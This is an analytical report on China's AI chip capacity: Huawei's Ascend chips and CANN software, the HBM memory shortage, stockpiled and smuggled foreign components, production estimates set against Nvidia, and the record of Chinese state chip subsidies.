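A chip reaches its peak speed only if software keeps its arithmetic units busy. Most AI developers write their models in a general framework such as PyTorch. The chipmaker's own software then translates each operation into small programs for the chip, called kernels, and manages the chip's memory and communication with other chips. Nvidia's software for this is CUDA. Huawei first released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind CUDA.

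Part of the difficulty was in the hardware. Earlier Ascend chips used SIMD, a design in which one instruction applies to a whole block of data. SIMD takes up little silicon, but it is hard to program and doesn't fit software written for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's CUDA is built around SIMT, in which the programmer writes instructions for a single thread and the chip runs many threads in parallel, each on its own piece of data. SIMT copes better with data scattered around memory. The Ascend 950 supports both designs. It can also read memory in blocks as small as 128 bytes, down from 512, so it wastes less bandwidth when fetching a few scattered values. Huawei spent silicon on these changes even while shrinking the dies, which suggests that it saw programming as a serious obstacle to sales.

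Huawei has chosen to make CANN more open than CUDA, which is proprietary. Xu promised that the company would open the interfaces to CANN's compiler and publish the source code of the rest by the end of 2025. Huawei also pledged 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power a year and 30,000 development boards to outside programmers. Programmers can now use Ascend chips through popular tools, including PyTorch and vLLM, a program for running language models.

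Open code alone won't close the gap, because much of CUDA's strength comes from heavy use. Leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and find bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in its software or its next chip. Epoch AI argues that the same cycle could start in China. Developers there are short of computing power, so they have reason to optimise their code for Ascend. Many also publish their models and may be willing to share details with Huawei. But the cycle depends on developers using Ascend for their hardest work, and they still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them. Chinese chipmakers have also split their efforts across different software. Baidu's Kunlunxin, for instance, offers software that translates CUDA code for its chips, so its customers have little reason to learn CANN.

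### Training and running models on Chinese chips

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI.

Other developers report success. In 2025 Huawei's researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a language model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The training used 30% of the chips' peak speed. So Ascend chips can train large models, at least when Huawei is closely involved. In January 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu announced that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend hardware. This is better evidence that an outside company can train models on Ascend chips, but GLM-Image is far smaller, at around 16 billion parameters.

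Chinese chips are used much more often to run finished models than to train them. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. By peak arithmetic speed, those chips would equal about 80,000 H100s. Moore Threads has adapted its platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. But China's leading developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training, and the Chinese government had to withdraw its demands that they train on domestic chips.

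The difference makes sense because a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks, so a slow link or a software fault can hold up all of them. A trained model can run on a much smaller group of chips, and if one group fails, another can take over its requests. Engineers can also spend weeks tuning the software, since the model no longer changes.

### Huawei's road map

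In 2025 Xu set out a plan to release a new Ascend generation every year and double its computing speed each time. The 960 was due in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the 970 a year later. Epoch AI concluded from this plan that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It expected the 970 to be the first Ascend chip to come close to the B200, the Blackwell chip that Nvidia released in late 2024. It also expected the gap in 4-bit speed to reach a factor of about 17.5 in 2027, when Nvidia would be selling Rubin.

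Huawei revised the plan on 17 September 2026, after Epoch AI had published its estimate. The Ascend 960 now has two versions. The 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than first planned, and the 960PR is due in the third quarter. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the new specifications.

| Chip | Planned release | 8-bit speed | 4-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
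|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s |

The 960DT's earlier release date removes much of the increase in the performance gap that Epoch AI expected in 2027. At 4-bit precision, Rubin is 17.5 times as fast as the 950 but only 8.75 times as fast as the 960DT, which should now be on sale for most of that year.

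Huawei's lag in years varies with the measure. At 8 bits, its 960DT will match the H100 more than four years after Nvidia began shipping it. At 4 bits, the 970 will slightly exceed the B300 about three years after that chip's release, a lag at the lower end of Epoch AI's range. Huawei comes closest in memory bandwidth, where the 960DT should overtake Blackwell a little over two years after the B200 appeared.

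Most of the improvement in the new plan is in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei raised the 970's 4-bit speed from 8 to 14 PFLOPS but lowered its 8-bit speed from 4 to 3.6. The 960PR's 4-bit speed is twice what Huawei had planned for the 960, while its 8-bit speed is unchanged. Faster 4-bit arithmetic will help developers run models that work well at 4 bits, but it will do little for training, which mostly uses higher precision.

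All of these figures are targets, and improvements in the manufacturing process will contribute little to meeting them. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on N+3, the same process as the 950, and the 970 on the slightly denser N+4. Huawei will have to get most of the extra speed from larger dies or more dies per package, both of which lower yields.

The 960DT also needs a lot of memory. It has twice the 8-bit speed and twice the memory of the 144 GB version of the 950DT, so a given supply of HBM would provide the same total computing power in either chip. The same supply would provide a third less computing power in the 960DT than in the 96 GB version of the 950DT.

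## How many AI chips can China make?

Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. By peak arithmetic speed, they equal about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would put the national total at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

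Memory has limited Huawei's chip production more than processor dies have. SMIC can probably make enough dies for several times as many chips, but Chinese companies make very little high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei has relied on foreign HBM that it stockpiled or obtained through smugglers.

### Enough dies, too little memory

The table shows SemiAnalysis's forecasts of how many wafers a month SMIC will process on its 7 nm-class and better lines, and how many CXMT will devote to HBM.

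| Wafers a month | End of 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC, advanced logic | 45,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 | no estimate |
| CXMT, HBM | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |

SemiAnalysis called its SMIC figures conservative, and they leave out the factories that Huawei is building for itself.

AI chips need only a small part of this logic capacity. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example, one wafer provides enough working dies for about 31 Ascend 950s or nine 910Cs. If one in five packages then fails, Huawei's 2026 output would take about 3,600 wafers a month for the 950s and 5,000 for the 910Cs, together 14% of SMIC's capacity. The true share is probably lower, because some 910Cs use dies from TSMC.

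Huawei's phone chips come from the same production lines. Making fifty million of them a year would take roughly another 12,000 wafers a month, which still leaves SMIC with plenty of spare capacity. Yet 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) reports that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's phone business, has said China's advanced capacity cannot meet demand for both phones and AI chips. Yu may have meant all the chips customers want to buy, which is far more than 1.5 million. Or yields may be much lower than in the example. If they were a third as high, Huawei's phones and AI chips together would use all of SMIC's 2026 capacity.

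There is better evidence that memory was the tighter limit in 2025. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but Huawei could not finish many of these chips for lack of HBM. It calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had HBM for every die, but only about 300,000 using Chinese HBM alone. China's negotiators seemed to agree that memory was the tighter limit, because in trade talks in 2025 they asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or access to TSMC.

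### CXMT's slow start in HBM

CXMT is good at making ordinary memory. It had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, making it the fourth-largest supplier. Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) reports that CXMT's latest phone memory is as fast as the mainstream products of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.

HBM is harder because CXMT has to etch vertical connections through each die, thin the dies and bond them into a stack, and one bad layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 95% chance of success, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks would work. CXMT had about 250,000 wafers a month of DRAM capacity in 2025, but had not yet installed the equipment to convert much of it to HBM.

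By the end of August 2026, CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to Reuters' *Chinas CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips the Information reports*. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon were testing it for products that could appear in 2027. Two months later, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two unnamed people as saying that only 20–30% of CXMT's output met specifications, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. CXMT expected to begin limited production by the end of the year.

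At a yield of 25%, a wafer provides just over a third as much usable memory as at 70%. So even if CXMT has reached 30,000 HBM wafers a month, its usable output might match that of only about 11,000 SK Hynix wafers. CXMT has also sent customers a revised design meant to raise the yield. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that, as of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, and Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer.

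The shortage has pushed up prices. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose. The price of Huawei's 950PR went from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, according to 虎嗅网. That chip probably doesn't use standard HBM, so its price increase may mean that ordinary memory or processor dies are in short supply too.

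### Foreign dies and foreign memory

Huawei obtained its foreign dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei ended up with more than 2.9 million Ascend dies.

These dies could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counts 507,000 chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one logic die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two. Together they contain at most 2.2 million dies, and Huawei would have needed about 2.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that TSMC may have made the vast majority of these dies, or even all. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC made many of them. Either way, shipments up to 2025 are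 weak evidence of how much SMIC can produce. The Ascend 950 is a better test because it relies much more on SMIC's dies.

China's stockpile of foreign HBM was larger still, at about 13 million stacks. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the US announced controls on HBM in December 2024 and when they took full effect. A 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

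Epoch AI estimates how much was left for 2026 as follows:

1. Each stack holds 16 GB, and Huawei received 80% of them, or about 166 million GB.
2. By the end of 2025, Huawei had used this memory in 300,000 910Bs with 64 GB each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 GB each, a total of 97 million GB.
3. One package in five failed and took its memory with it, so Huawei actually used up about 122 million GB.
4. The remaining 45 million GB, with the same failure rate, would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

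The answer depends heavily on the packaging yield, which outsiders do not know. Huawei would have enough left for about 410,000 chips if 90% of packages worked instead of 80%, but only 150,000 if 70% worked.

Smuggling is even harder to measure. SemiAnalysis reported that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, supplied China with HBM attached to non-functional chips. Epoch AI treats all of the two companies' revenue above its usual level as sales of smuggled HBM at $15 per GB, and assumes 80% of the memory went to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative. SemiAnalysis thought in 2025 that this route had closed, though others might remain. The assumed price may also be too low, because Reuters' sources say HBM can cost several times more through unofficial channels. At three times the price, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory.

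### Adding up 2026

Epoch AI bases its 2026 estimate on the memory available for each type of chip. In the table, a 910C counts as 0.79 of an H100 and each version of the 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign HBM from the stockpile | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
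| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

The figure for the 910C is higher than 280,000 because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM in some of its 2025 chips, which left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000. Chips with foreign HBM make up only a third of the chips in the table but provide 43% of the computing power.

Epoch AI's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both totals rest largely on Huawei's plans. Half of Epoch AI's total is the 950PR, and its figure for that chip is a production plan reported by Tom's Hardware.

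The estimate that Huawei would make 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM now looks optimistic. Those chips would need 960,000 working HBM stacks in a year when CXMT was only beginning limited production of HBM3E, although it might have supplied an older type. If Huawei made none of them, its output would fall to 1.26 million units, equivalent to 760,000 H100s. That would be 3.3% of Nvidia's output instead of 3.8%.

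According to Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026), the company expected about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, based on orders received by the spring. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, close to the 950PR's price at the start of the year but far below the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumes for the 950DT. The revenue is therefore consistent with Huawei selling mostly 950PRs and few 950DTs that year, unless large orders arrived later.

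None of this changes the comparison with Nvidia much. Even at the end of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, Huawei's output is only 6% of Nvidia's.

### Output with Chinese HBM alone

Huawei can use its stockpile only once, so Epoch AI also modelled what the company could make with HBM from CXMT and XMC alone. Epoch AI assumes XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. In the model, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese designers compete for it.

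The model treats the wafer figures for CXMT as the rate reached at the end of each year, and assumes that a wafer takes five months to become a finished chip. Most chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026. If output rose steadily, CXMT started about 9,000 HBM wafers a month in that period, rather than 30,000. These two adjustments cut the 2026 estimate by three quarters.

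The gap in computing power between the two companies is then the product of two smaller gaps:

gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per GB

| Year | Usable HBM | Computing power per GB | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73× | 2.7× | nearly 200× |
| 2028 | 11× | 9× | about 100× |

The first gap is so large in 2026 because Nvidia buys about half of the world's HBM, while CXMT has few HBM wafers and poor yields. The second exists because Nvidia's chips have more computing power per gigabyte of HBM. At 8-bit precision, a B300 has 1.5 times as much per gigabyte as a 96 GB 950DT, and a Rubin has nearly six times as much. Nvidia's 2026 output is a mix of B300 and Rubin chips.

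By 2028, CXMT's expansion and better yields should narrow the memory gap, but Nvidia's chips will improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei would make around 1 million H100-equivalents that year and Nvidia nearly 100 million. The production gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, at 71-fold in 2026 and 32-fold in 2028.

The 200-fold figure leaves out the 950PR, so it understates what China can make from its own parts. If that chip's memory is Chinese, Huawei's domestic output in 2026 is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the gap is about 46-fold. However, the 950PR's low bandwidth makes it a limited substitute.

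The 100-fold gap for 2028 depends heavily on the Rubin Ultra, a chip Nvidia has not yet released. Epoch AI assumes it will have 256 GB of memory, but reports range from 192 GB to 1 TB. With 1 TB and the same speed, the chip would have a quarter as much computing power per GB as Epoch AI assumes. If HBM also limited how many Nvidia could make, the gap would shrink to about 25-fold. Epoch AI puts the gap at more than 20-fold even at the extremes of its confidence intervals.

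Smuggling high-bandwidth memory (HBM) could not close the gap between Huawei and Nvidia either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provided, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, still only 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB.

### Why other estimates differ

Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by a factor of four.

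| Source | Date of estimate | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | none |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with CXMT's HBM alone |
| McGuire, median case | December 2025 | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, aggressive case | December 2025 | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates differ partly because the sources count different things. The Commerce Department's figure was for AI chips that China would make, and may have excluded chips with TSMC's dies, which SemiAnalysis includes. SemiAnalysis' low figure for 2026 leaves out smuggled HBM and chips that don't use HBM, such as the 950PR. Those chips make up more than half of Epoch AI's total. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis as expecting only 200,000–300,000 finished chips in 2025, but SemiAnalysis' September report gives 805,000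 for 2025 and about 200,000–300,000 for 2026.

Counting dies as finished chips can double an estimate of production. In Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, people familiar with Huawei's plans said it would make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies for all Ascend chips. Since the 910C and the 950 each have two logic dies, 1.6 million dies would make about 800,000 chips. Huawei can also store dies while it waits for memory, so dies made in one year may not ship in finished chips until the next.

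Estimates of total computing power also depend on the precision at which chips are compared, because the B300's lead over the Ascend 950 is 50% larger at 4 bits than at 8. McGuire uses a different measure of computing power from Epoch AI but reaches a similar result. Huawei's output in 2026 is under 3% of Nvidia's in the median case and about 4% in the aggressive one. Even if Huawei doubled production to 4 million chips in 2027, McGuire expects its output to fall to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's is growing faster.

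Huawei does not publish a chip count. In September 2026 it announced that it had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes, its large linked systems, to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). If each were a full CloudMatrix 384, together they would contain at least 384,000 chips. That total is consistent with any of the higher estimates, because Huawei also sells chips in smaller systems.

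Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, has also said that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, citing Huawei's own data but giving no market share or method. This is plausible for legal sales. 虎嗅网 reports that licensed shipments of Nvidia's H200 to China brought in under $900 million in one recent quarter, less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data centre revenue. Huawei's expected $12 billion a year averages $3 billion a quarter. But Nvidia is largely shut out of the Chinese market, so Huawei can lead it while making very few chips by world standards. Xu also said that Huawei could not come close to meeting demand in China, and urged suppliers to produce more.

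### What 12 to 18 million would take

In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

The scenario requires Chinese companies to process 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030, well above the 1.4 million in some industry forecasts, and to use 30% of them, or 600,000 a month, for HBM. That HBM volume is 18 times the rate expected at the end of 2026. At 1.4 million wafers and the same HBM share, Huawei's output would fall to 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents. CXMT, XMC and newer producers would also have to install enough stacking equipment and raise their yields, and Huawei would have to keep most of the HBM for itself.

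Huawei would also need a much faster chip. Epoch AI assumed that the Ascend 980 would reach 16 PFLOPS at 4 bits, which implies about 8 at 8 bits if the ratio is the same as the 950's. Huawei now plans for 28 PFLOPS at 4 bits but 7.2 at 8 bits, which would slightly lower the number of H100-equivalents.

With that much memory, processor dies could become the bottleneck. At the yields assumed earlier, a wafer of Ascend 950 dies produces about 12.5 H100-equivalents after packaging losses. Making 12 to 18 million would take 80,000 to 120,000 wafers a month on SMIC's N+3 process. If SMIC could use N+5 and chip speed rose in line with transistor density, it would need 55,000 to 83,000. Even the lower range would use most or all of the advanced capacity SemiAnalysis expects SMIC to have in 2027, leaving little for phones or other companies' AI chips.

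## What has state money bought?

State money has helped China build the world's largest chipmaking capacity, a profitable memory maker, competitive etching and deposition tools, and a process as dense as TSMC's N6. It has not yet bought EUV machines, HBM in volume or a foundry that can keep pace with TSMC. Even the largest phase of China's national chip fund has less capital than TSMC plans to invest in 2026 alone.

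### The national fund and other support

The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, mostly buys shares in chip companies. TrendForce's *China’s Big Fund Phase III Pivot* (2026) describes what its three phases have bought, and Caixin's *China Piles $47.5 Billion Into ‘Big Fund III’ to Boost Chip Development* (2024) gives the size of the third phase.

| Phase | Launched | Capital | Main investments |
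|---|---|---|---|
| I | 2014 | about 130 billion yuan | Factories, including SMIC, Hua Hong and the flash-memory maker YMTC |
| II | 2019 | about 200 billion yuan | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC and their suppliers |
| III | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | Tools, materials, packaging and AI chips |

Cities and state companies run their own funds. In July 2026, Shenzhen launched a 10 billion yuan fund, according to TrendForce, and the state insurer China Life was setting up one worth $737 million (Feng, 2026, *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation*).

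The state also gives tax breaks and electricity discounts, separately from its funds. Under rules from 2020, companies making chips at 28 nm or better can be exempt from corporate income tax for up to ten years. In 2025 Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that run on Chinese chips, which use more power for the same work.

The government also steers buyers. Reuters reported in November 2025 that regulators had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and to remove foreign ones from projects less than 30% complete. A month later, it reported that chipmakers adding capacity had to buy at least half of their new equipment from Chinese suppliers. These rules cost the treasury little because the buyers bear the cost of a worse product.

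Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei held 28%, according to IDC figures cited in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). It is unclear how much of Nvidia's fall was due to procurement rules, because US export controls were restricting its supply at the same time.

### Pledged, raised and spent

Adding up these announcements would give a large but meaningless total, because some of the biggest sums were only proposals. In December 2022, unnamed sources told Reuters about a package of more than 1 trillion yuan over five years (*China readying $143 billion package for its chip firms*, carried by The Business Standard). Three years later, Bloomberg's sources described a package of 200 to 500 billion yuan, with the amounts and recipients still undecided (Financial Express, *China prepares $70 bn in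 chip sector incentives*, 2025). China's planning agency promised more fiscal and financial support in November 2026, but Xinhua's report gave no figure (*China to beef up support for emerging pillar industries*, 2026).

A fund can take years to collect and spend its official capital. Six state banks pledged 114 billion of the 344 billion yuan in the Big Fund's third phase, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024), and they have ten years to pay it in. *China's Big Fund Phase 3* (Li) reports that the fund began work with about 160 billion yuan, most of which went into subsidiary funds that then look for companies to invest in. By August 2026, the deals for which TrendForce gives a price totaled 750 million yuan, or 0.2% of the fund's capital, but the real total is certainly higher because many deals have no published price.

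The same yuan can also be counted several times. A bank's pledge becomes part of the Big Fund's capital, the fund uses it to buy new SMIC shares, and SMIC spends it on machines and reports it as capital spending. Some deals bring in no new money. The Big Fund, for example, became SMIC's third-largest shareholder in June 2026 (Cao 2026, *China’s Big Fund becomes SMIC’s third-largest shareholder after record buyout*) by exchanging its stake in one of SMIC's Beijing factories for shares in the parent company.

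### What the competition spends

SMIC spent $7.33 billion on capital investment in 2024, according to the investment analysts at Dolphin Research, and expected to spend the same or slightly more in 2025 (Che and Goh, *China's Top Contract Chipmaker Sees Strong Q3 Growth, Profits*). TSMC spent about $30 billion in 2024. In July 2026 it raised its 2026 budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion (CNA, *台積電調升今年資本支出到600億至640億美元*, 2026), and in October it left the budget unchanged (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026). The new budget is more than eight times what SMIC spent in 2024, and much of SMIC's spending goes on older processes. Among the memory makers, Samsung's chip division invested about $34 billion in 2024 and Micron about $8 billion.

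Relative to its size, though, SMIC invests far more than TSMC. In 2024 it invested an amount equal to about 91% of its $8 billion in sales, compared with about 33% at TSMC. Few private shareholders would accept that for long, especially at SMIC's margins. Its gross margin, the share of sales left after manufacturing costs, fell to 19.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade paper. State investors have enabled SMIC to keep building faster than its own profits could support.

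Other governments subsidise chips too. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories, plus a 25% tax credit, which Congress later raised to 35%. South Korea announced a package of 33 trillion won (about $23 billion) in 2025, much of it loans, and Japan has promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by 2030. These totals mix grants, loans and guarantees, so they are as hard to compare as China's.

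The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimates how much state support each company received. Across 15 industries, Chinese firms received three to eight times as much support, relative to revenue, as firms in OECD countries between 2005 and 2024, according to the OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026). In semiconductors, the OECD estimates that support averaged just over 2% of revenue worldwide, but nearly 10% for Chinese firms in 2021 and 2022.

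In *OECD's Subsidy-Centric Narrative of China’s Emerging Industries Is Increasingly Flawed and Outdated*, Zhu and Guo, two economists at a Chinese think tank, dispute the OECD's method, mainly how it decides that a loan is cheap. The OECD treats China's benchmark lending rate as the rate for the safest borrowers, but almost half of Chinese loans are priced below it. Zhu and Guo also find that SMIC's government subsidies fell from nearly 5% of its revenue in 2018 to 2.3% in 2025.

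Zhu and Guo's point about loans matters more for steel than for chips, since the OECD says cheap loans are a small part of the support for technology firms. Government share purchases are a larger problem for both sides. The OECD's database does not yet count them, and Zhu and Guo treat equity as market finance. Yet the Big Fund's second phase put $1.5 billion into SMIC in a single investment, nearly ten times the subsidies SMIC received in 2018. Buying shares is not a subsidy if a private investor would have paid the same price, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether one would have. Both sets of figures therefore probably understate the help SMIC has had.

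### A failure in Wuhan and a success in Hefei

Local governments compete to attract chip factories, and some have been easy to fool. Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, started in 2017 with a plan to invest 128 billion yuan and make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. A little-known private company held 90% of it but put in almost no money, so a district government in Wuhan carried most of the risk. HSMC hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, and held a ceremony when its first ASML machine arrived. Within weeks it had used the machine as collateral for a bank loan. The district admitted in 2020 that the project was short of funds, and HSMC dismissed its staff in 2021 without having made a commercial chip.

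CXMT also began with city money, in Hefei in 2016, but it acquired designs and patents that came from Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and could still buy foreign tools. Even so, a consultant told TechNode (2019) that it would be "extremely hard to gain market share" but that government funding could keep such companies going.

Both halves of that forecast were reasonable. CXMT lost about 32 billion yuan between 2022 and 2024, but its state shareholders, including the Big Fund with 8.73%, kept their stakes. Then a worldwide shortage pushed up memory prices. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.71 billion yuan ($17.8 billion), seven times as much as a year earlier and more than five times SMIC's. Zhang reports that CXMT's chief executive credited higher output and better yields as well as prices. State money kept the company in business until it was good enough to profit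 from a boom that nobody could have guaranteed.

Memory suits this approach because one company's ordinary DRAM can replace another's, and a newcomer can sell whatever it makes at the market price. The approach works less well for HBM, where CXMT does not yet have good yields despite its large profits.

### Where the money worked

The clearest gains are in older chips. The industry association SEMI expects China to have the most installed capacity of any country in both 2026 and 2027. DIGITIMES expected it to have 31% of foundry capacity at 28 nm by 2027. But China built more capacity than the market needed. Caixin's *Chip Foundries Kick Off State-Backed Consolidation Drive* (2025) describes a global surplus of older-generation chips and Beijing's shift from building many factories to combining them into a few national champions.

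Toolmakers are a second success, and they cost the state little. The Big Fund's first phase put 60–70% of its money into manufacturing and only about 1% each into equipment and materials, according to TrendForce (2025). The fund backed Naura, which makes etching and deposition tools. DIGITIMES reports that Naura made a profit of 5.62 billion yuan in 2024, more than SMIC did. US export controls helped by giving Chinese factories a reason to try Naura's machines. With hindsight, the fund spent too little on tools while foreign ones were still easy to buy, and its third phase is trying to make up for that.

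In packaging, the Big Fund backed JCET and Tongfu, which reportedly package Huawei's AI chips. In logic, the best result is N+3, which has high costs and trails TSMC by about five years. China has also missed its broader targets. The fund aimed for China to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund* (2026). The share in 2020 was about a sixth.

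### Sharing SMIC's processes

The state can also order a company to share what it has learned. It reportedly made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to HLMC, a foundry in the Hua Hong group. Ahmad and Wagner are the only source for this, and they give no terms or timetable.

If they are right, sanctions aimed at SMIC alone will matter less. The United States blacklisted SMIC in December 2020, so its suppliers know to be careful. Hua Hong is an established maker of older chips, so it has ordinary reasons to buy many of the same DUV machines. Since 2022, US rules have also covered tools for any Chinese factory that makes advanced logic chips, but officials can enforce those rules only if they know which factories make such chips. Ahmad and Wagner expect Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head to benefit from the extra capacity.

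Even with a licence, HLMC would have to tune hundreds of production steps to its own machines, and N+3 leaves little room for error. For a year or two, HLMC might well waste more wafers than SMIC does. The order may also make SMIC less keen to develop N+4 if it expects to have to hand that over too.

### Did subsidy fail, or did it work slowly?

One reading of this record is that subsidies fail at the leading edge. After twelve years of the Big Fund, SMIC is further behind TSMC than it was when the fund began its second phase. The lag also predates the toughest export controls. SMIC began making 14 nm chips in late 2019, about four years after TSMC started making its equivalent, even though SMIC could then buy nearly all the tools it needed for them.

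The other reading is that subsidies have worked, but slowly, under restrictions that would have stopped an unsubsidized industry. Two foundries that faced no such restrictions, UMC in Taiwan and GlobalFoundries in the United States, decided in 2018 that chips at 7 nm and below were not worth the cost. SMIC carried on without EUV, and its lag has grown by only about a year since 2019. But subsidies can't replace everything that the controls took away. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024) finds that foundries learn across borders, probably through their customers and suppliers, and warns that companies can choose to withhold that knowledge.

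The slow-progress reading fits the evidence better, though subsidies don't explain all of the progress. Export controls also contributed by cutting Huawei off from TSMC, which gave SMIC a rich customer willing to buy expensive chips. The slow-progress reading doesn't imply that SMIC will catch up.

SMIC's yields would help to settle the question, but the company does not publish them. If many N+2 dies are still defective after three years of production on good DUV machines, part of the problem is how SMIC runs its factories, and more money won't fix that. If yields are now close to what TSMC got from similar machines, the missing equipment explains more of the gap.

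Japan's Rapidus is a useful comparison for SMIC. Founded in 2022, it had about 1.7 trillion yen in government support by the spring of 2025 and aims to mass-produce 2 nm chips in 2027. Like SMIC, it depends on the state, but it has technology from IBM and EUV machines. If it reaches good yields on time, that would suggest that SMIC is behind because it lacks access to tools and know-how. If Rapidus fails despite having both, subsidizing leading-edge chipmaking will look like a poor investment even without export controls.

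## Why is the leading-edge supply chain so hard to copy?

Making leading-edge chips requires optics, lasers, plasma physics, chemistry, precision mechanics, measurement and software, and engineers have to tune each to the others. Small weaknesses compound over hundreds of steps, so a country can nearly match the leaders at every step and still produce few working chips.

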